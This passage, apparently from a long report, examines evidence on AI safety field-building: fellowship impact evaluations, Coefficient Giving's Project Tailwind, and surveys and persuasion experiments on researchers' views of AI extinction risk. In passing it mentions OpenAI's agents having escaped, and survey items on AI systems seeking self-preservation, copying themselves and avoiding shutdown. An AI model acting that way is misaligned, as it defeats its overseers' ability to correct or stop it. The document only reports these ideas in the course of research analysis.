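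### Who would have come anyway

Suppose that 100 people complete a fellowship and 78 of them go on to work in AI safety. (These numbers are invented.) If 60 of the 100 would have entered the field without it, the programme added 18 people. At $27,000 each, the fellowships cost $2.7 million, which is about $35,000 for each of the 78 but $150,000 for each of the 18. If 10 of those 18 took jobs that equally good people from outside the field would otherwise have filled, the field gained only eight workers.

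Programmes usually ask their alumni what would have happened without the programme. In an earlier MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and only 46 per cent of alumni answered. Thomas-Walters thinks it may matter more that 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are likely to have found another way into the field.

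Applicants who narrowly missed a place could provide a better comparison, just as researchers who narrowly missed a company grant could. If 78 per cent of the people just above the cutoff were working in the field 18 months later, and 60 per cent of those just below it, the fellowship probably caused most of the 18-point gap. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design when a score decides who gets in. Researchers could look up both groups on LinkedIn without surveying anyone, though Thomas-Walters notes that they would need a legal basis for using old applications this way.

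She checked 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and Anthropic's own fellowship. None had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their employment claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome. AI Safety Camp, one of the least funded, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

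MATS would be a good programme to study first, by comparing the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on the same mentor's waiting list. The waiting lists had 63 names in total in summer 2026. This would be fairer than comparing applicants just above and just below the programme's scoring cut-off. Language models score the applications, and the score helps decide who may apply to individual mentors, but the mentors' rankings decide who becomes a fellow. Applicants just above the cut-off hardly ever get a place, so crossing it makes almost no difference to their chances.

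MATS (2026) found that applications explained only between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A programming test that helped people get in did not predict those ratings. However, mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted, so these results probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones in the whole pool.

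One cohort would be too small to estimate the difference precisely. With 63 people in each group and the invented rates of 78 and 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 34 percentage points. Pooling five cohorts of that size would narrow it to about 11 to 25 points.

Some rejected applicants apply again, and others join rival programmes. In summer 2026, 569 applicants to MATS had applied before, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Comparing participants with rejected applicants would therefore measure what MATS adds beyond a person's next-best option. A donor choosing between fellowships needs to know that, but the comparison could make every fellowship look nearly useless even if the field would be much smaller with no fellowships at all.

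Studies of other research programmes differ widely on whether taking part makes people more likely to pursue research. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* used a cut-off in Dutch Research Council data and found that rejected applicants were as likely to stay in academia as those who got the grant. By contrast, young doctors who trained at the US National Institutes of Health during the Vietnam War were twice as likely to choose research-focused jobs as similar applicants who passed the first screen but were not selected. Either result is plausible for AI safety programmes.

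Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, since human-level AI may be only a few years away. Mentors volunteer their time and want the best fellows, so he opposes choosing between applicants at random. That is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but researchers could look up people MATS has already rejected without depriving any mentor of a fellow. They could also measure speed by comparing how long fellows and rejected applicants took to find a first job.

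Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never shared the investigations publicly. They may well have given Coefficient good reasons for its grants, but outsiders can't judge that, and a grantmaker that has backed a programme since 2019 has some interest in concluding that it works.

An organiser at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that the three best participants in a course often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off leaves them out. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. But even a small chance of changing what such a person does could be worth a great deal. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and plans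 to track rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Too many researchers, too few organisers

People inside the field have other complaints about how it recruits. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers, while most programmes train junior researchers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that the focus on researchers leaves too few people for advocacy and running organisations. Those jobs then tend to go to former researchers, who may not be especially good at them.

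Kidd blames status. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post he wrote with ChatGPT, he argues that the community admires researchers and prolific writers more than people who start organisations or train others. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he does both.

Critics of this view reply that the field lacks good ideas more than it lacks founders, and that fast growth would lower its standards. Kidd answers that many research agendas could use more people, and that recruiting outsiders is a good way to get new ideas. Others point out that many of the best organisations had founders who wrote a lot and understood the problems deeply, so training founders separately from researchers might be a mistake. Large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can also hire many researchers, even if nobody founds a new organisation.

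Employers' accounts of the shortage seem to conflict. *There should be more AI safety orgs* describes a hiring round with far more acceptable candidates than jobs, whereas Coefficient said in 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Both could be right if the candidates are mostly junior and the unfilled jobs mostly senior. Thomas-Walters suggests checking how long vacancies stay open and how often employers have to readvertise them.

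People who could fill senior jobs have few programmes to join. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making a serious effort to enter the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* could name only one programme designed for mid-career people, a workshop that might never run again. The proposal favours events like Praxis, whose organisers invited champion debaters instead of taking applications, and introduced them to AI safety. Such an event also tests persuasion better than an ordinary course does, because the guests did not sign up out of interest in the subject, though they can still decline the invitation.

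A more basic worry is that training programmes supply staff to the companies whose work the safety school fears. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 alumni, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Defenders reply that the safety field is so small that each recruit enlarges it by a greater proportion. If 10,000 people worked on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, adding 500 to each group would raise safety's share from one in 11 to one in eight. That is an improvement only if the new safety researchers' work more than makes up for dangerous systems arriving sooner.

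### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs founders. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes grants there, complained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (posted as lukeprog, 2025) that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted to support. Muehlhauser had interviewed Frickel in 2014 about how intellectual movements succeed.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant: $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand it. Promising candidates submit a proposal, and the best go to a short pitch meeting and get a decision soon afterwards. According to *About Project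 Tailwind*, Coefficient is also setting up a network of talent scouts and will pay a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

Coefficient particularly wants staff from the leading AI companies, and it thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects. People who feared AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic to build it, and Coefficient is now offering some of those companies' employees money and competitive salaries to leave.

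Coefficient Giving is also making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. Speed makes sense if powerful AI is only a few years away, but it leaves less time to notice a weak plan. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to this work in 2026. A commitment can cover several years of payments, so the estimate that looked too high beside its annual budget may be right.

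Tailwind's staff reject proposals that don't directly address catastrophic risks from AI. The call may persuade some talented outsiders to take those risks seriously, but it will also attract people who already do, and perhaps a few who simply tailor their proposals to a funder with $200 million. The call is too new to have results. Coefficient could learn a lot by tracking the founders it narrowly turns down to see how many start the same organisation with other funding.

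### How the other schools train people

AI ethics relies more on doctoral training, which gives a supervisor several years to influence a student, while MATS has 12 weeks. The student can also leave with a qualification that employers outside the field recognise. But the shared outlook in a department full of fairness researchers may come from admissions as much as from teaching.

Government fellowships give a school a way into policymaking. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in US government and policy jobs, was one of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, so it too had no published comparison group. A placement shows that a fellow reached a policymaking office, but not that the fellow changed policy or that the office would otherwise have hired someone with different views.

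Accelerationist investors train people through start-up programmes and their own networks. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) runs the *Talent Engineer Fellowship*, an eight-week course for about 40 engineers and recruiters in San Francisco and New York. The course covers how companies find talented staff, so a fellow could make useful contacts at an accelerationist firm without forming an opinion about AI regulation.

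Employment figures for doctoral graduates or start-up founders would not show how many had joined a school of thought, because a job title rarely shows what someone believes about AI. To find out, a university or investor would have to survey all its applicants before choosing among them and again a few years later.

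## What surveys and persuasion experiments show

Researchers can also ask people what they believe, instead of inferring it from their jobs, papers or donations. They have surveyed AI scientists about human extinction since 2016, and a few have tried to change people's minds and measured the effect.

### How common the worry is among AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from October 2023. The group asked 1,321 of these respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

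The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 95 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the mean is 14 per cent. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, though it doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

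The typical view has hardly changed. AI Impacts has found a median risk estimate of at least 5 per cent in every survey since 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers' combined forecast of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a change of three or four points could have gone unnoticed, but a large shift in opinion would have shown up. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023 when they decided that human-level AI might come sooner, but most of their colleagues seem to have moved their forecasts earlier without becoming more worried.

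Many researchers also accept the argument without wanting to act on it. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an advanced system to do what people want instead of exactly what they asked for. 54 per cent of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

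O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and got a very different picture. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or jobs (7.1 per cent).

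These results are compatible. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction and thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain may well name misinformation as the main worry. The low figure for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. Their 51 categories included separate ones for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is a minority about as large as the group worried about malicious use.

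In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the survey did not define, is inevitable. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who did not). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in powerful AI can therefore lead to either the safety school or accelerationism, much as Brennan argued in comparing Yudkowsky with Andreessen.

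O'Donovan and colleagues describe other surveys in which many scientists had mixed feelings about AI. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. About as many thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but they said so before the advances of 2026.

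All these answers predate the escape of OpenAI's agents and this year's results in mathematics. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they will also be too old to show how researchers reacted to these events.

### Who answers the surveys

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and the rest may think differently. Suppose a third of all researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more, and were twice as likely as the others to reply. They would make up half of the respondents, and the median would be 5 per cent even though two-thirds of the field thought the chance was lower.

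Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey and declined to take it because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who have less email to answer. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES.

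Grace's *FAQ* (2025) answered several of these criticisms. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have known the survey would ask about it. AI Impacts offered participants $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction.

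Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines or had discussed them only a few times. Their median was also 5 per cent, so AI safety activists can't have produced that figure by taking part in large numbers.

However, this also makes the 5 per cent less impressive. A researcher who has never considered the question may write "5 per cent" to mean that extinction is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Grace replies that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Still, the safety school can hardly have persuaded the people who gave their estimates after almost no contact with its arguments.

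O'Donovan and colleagues had more respondents than Grace but a lower response rate. They report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Counting only the 4,260 usable responses to 99,516 invitations, the rate was 4.3 per cent. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, and they offered no payment to attract people who were less interested.

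### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The table shows what each group was asked to estimate.

| Cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
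| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, because the second includes the first. Respondents still gave the first a higher probability, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. Neither figure therefore precisely measures what researchers believe.

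Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see why occupations should take 69 years longer.

The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment on college graduates by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some of the graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. She points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally round to 0 or 1 per cent than to 5 per cent.

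People who report surveys can also change the meaning of an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a commenter under *Introducing LEAP* objected that the two are different. Experts who all thought rapid progress was 23 per cent likely could still expect nearly all the panel to agree in 2030 about whether it had happened.

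### AI company staff and the public

Like the researchers, Americans give different answers depending on whether a pollster mentions extinction, and many who endorse a warning about it worry more about immediate problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 per cent of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears, job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64 per cent. The next was becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56 per cent.

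In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared the results of polls it had run in August of its own staff and the American public. Among the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as against 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

That agreement makes it less likely that the public's lower expectations come only from not knowing about current systems. Staff and the public differed about where the technology was heading. People who expect fast progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees also see unreleased models, hear colleagues' forecasts and own shares that will be worth more if AI succeeds. Anthropic could begin to separate these causes by asking new employees the same question in their first week and again after a year.

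The comparison shows that company staff and the public have very different expectations of AI, which may partly explain why they find different warnings plausible. It doesn't measure how many people in either group fear extinction. People can expect AI to become very capable without fearing it. An accelerationist, for example, would readily predict a Nobel-level discovery, which could be a cure for a disease.

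### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field surveyed people with experience in machine learning to find out why experts disagree about the existential risk from AI (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 answered.

Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many people held a mixture of views from both clusters. 77 per cent said researchers should be concerned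 about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent said people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The least worried people also knew the least about the safety school's ideas. Field asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

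Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, a course explaining the ideas should increase concern and could persuade many researchers. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. If they learned the safety terms because they were concerned, teaching those terms to sceptics might have no effect.

Recruitment could produce the same pattern. Field did the research during a fellowship with ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from that programme. Suppose that 80 ordinary researchers respond, of whom 20 know the safety terms and 60 do not, and that 40 per cent of each group are worried, so knowing the terms makes no difference. If the survey also includes eight safety fellows who all know the terms and are all worried, the worried share among those who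 know the terms rises to 16 out of 28, or 57 per cent, while it stays at 40 per cent among the others.

Field's sample included about eight safety researchers. The percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people, made up of 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the pattern depends on them, but it wouldn't separate persuasion from selection, because academics also choose what to read.

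The relationship was fairly weak even with the safety researchers included. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and survival, correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, and most of the disagreement among these experts must have other sources.

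Some of the sceptics may also know more than Field's summary suggests. Field writes there that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. In the detailed results, 63 per cent fell into the two lowest categories, "never heard of it" and "heard of it", so 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

### Four things to read

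Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to test persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Because chance decided who read what, any lasting difference between the groups should come from the passages. There were four:

- **Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine".** The author of a leading AI textbook explains the fear that advanced systems will pursue the wrong goals. Readers found this the most convincing passage, but their views did not change significantly.
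- **Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".** A well-known computer scientist warns about several powerful technologies, with more attention to others than to AI. It had no significant effect either.
- **Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness".** A former OpenAI researcher describes the near future in vivid, emotional terms. Field again found no significant effect.
- **An article from WIRED.** It reports on a way to prevent malicious uses of AI, without mentioning AGI or extinction. This was the comparison text, and its readers responded much like everyone else.

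Concern rose slightly overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes the similar results as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may become defensive when challenged.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, and Field does not report how many read each passage. An equal split would have put about 22 in each group. With groups that small and answers this varied, comparing the final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. A few minutes of reading would have to move the average reader from "neutral" to "agree". Comparing how much each person changed is more sensitive but could still easily miss a shift that would matter across thousands of readers.

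### An evening at Harvard

A longer encounter did seem to change some minds. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares asked the roughly 180 attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and matched the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

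The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and only six lowered it. As the table shows, the changes were largest among people who had heard less about the subject. One further person, who had heard nothing about it, also raised their estimate.

| How much they had heard before | People | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
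| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

So many more people moved up than down that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But there was no control group of similar people who took the same surveys after hearing a different talk or none. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about disaster, or because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares also didn't survey people again weeks later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

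Soares tried to persuade the audience and was also one of the two people who reported the result, while Kestin led the discussion. That isn't a reason to think they misreported anything, and they discuss many of the study's limitations themselves. But it would be better if someone with no stake in the talk's success ran the next study.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. A move from 59 to 61 per cent would therefore count as a rise of 20 points, and a move from 41 to 59 per cent as no change.

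Ten self-described experts are too few to show that well-informed people see through the argument, even though none of the ten raised their estimates. Among people who had heard "a great deal" before, 22 per cent raised theirs. If experts were equally likely to do so, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the ten would. Several may also have been safety researchers whose estimates were already settled.

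This audience was partly self-selected, since people had chosen to hear about a book with such a title, and its views were unusual even before the talk. Its mean estimate was then about three times that of the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, though Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Already, 93 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

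That may explain why Kestin and Soares did not find Field's pattern. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as those who knew little. If people new to the argument are more likely to attend such a talk when they are worried, the audience will include few unworried newcomers, the group that produced the pattern in Field's survey.

### Longer conversations

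In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers individually, presented the usual arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to a later analysis by Gates and Maheen Shermohammed. Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares followed up for as long. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and "a lasting effect" could mean a new career or just the memory of an interesting argument. The study also had no comparison group of researchers who saw the same months of AI news but weren't interviewed.

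The interviews were at least as useful for finding out why people disagreed. Field used 42 of the transcripts to choose the objections in the 2025 survey, including the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about and that people can simply turn a bad system off. Field also reports Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing. This matches Frickel and Gross's view that movements succeed by fitting their message to how the audience sees itself. But people can like an article without being persuaded by it, as the readers of Russell's passage showed.

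The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people on opposite sides of the question for much longer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events, and the other two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

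Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent, more than 160 times lower. Eighty hours of reading and discussion should have been enough for participants to learn the arguments, so Field's explanation, ignorance of those arguments, can't account for sceptics like these.

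The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. If they were right, even dramatic evidence will leave people like them far apart for some time.

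The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the median concerned participant. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists this among the striking conclusions of an interview with Karger, who worked on the project. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such harm, and how well society would respond in the meantime. But the thousand-year question also covers disasters other than extinction, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't isolate the effect of time.

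The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and most had probably thought about AI risk before. Like the experts at Harvard, they had less reason to change their minds than someone hearing the argument for the first time. The debate is good evidence that argument alone often fails to settle the question between informed opponents, but we can't infer much from it about how a student reacts to a first reading group.

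### Whether extinction stories distract people

Many members of the AI ethics school fear that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three online experiments and 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

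People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. The large number of participants and random assignment make this far stronger evidence of persuasion than a single lecture can provide, though the experiment measured the effect just a few minutes after people read the headlines.

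The result answers the version of the distraction argument that concerns individual readers, who can worry about two things at once and tick as many boxes on a survey as they like. But newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. A government that spends a year on a law about extinction may neglect a law about hiring software, even if every voter still cares about both. To test that, researchers would have to follow news coverage, budgets and bills after a burst of attention to existential risk, such as the one that followed the 2023 statement or Jacob Coxon's resignation.

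### Funders and founders

There doesn't seem to be any experiment on how funders or founders come to accept a school's view of AI. This is the largest gap in the research on persuasion, because a few rich people made a large difference to the safety school and to accelerationism. The closest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, which a major funder paid for, but its participants were forecasters and experts.

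Researchers, founders and funders are hard to study. There are few of them, they have little reason to take a survey, and a donor might object to a researcher choosing at random which arguments the donor sees. Their public accounts of why they changed their minds are also part of how they present themselves. The average response would be a poor measure of an argument's influence if one donor in a hundred responded by giving away a billion dollars.

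Some experiments would still be possible. A foundation could give its grantmakers a large set of proposals, attach a memo on AI risk to a random half, and check whether the memo changed the scores. Even 20 grantmakers would be enough for useful evidence if each scored 50 proposals. A start-up incubator could offer a random half of its new founders a talk on AI risk and the rest a talk on another subject. Two or three years later, it could compare what the two groups had built, whom they had hired and whether they had taken money from investors on either side.
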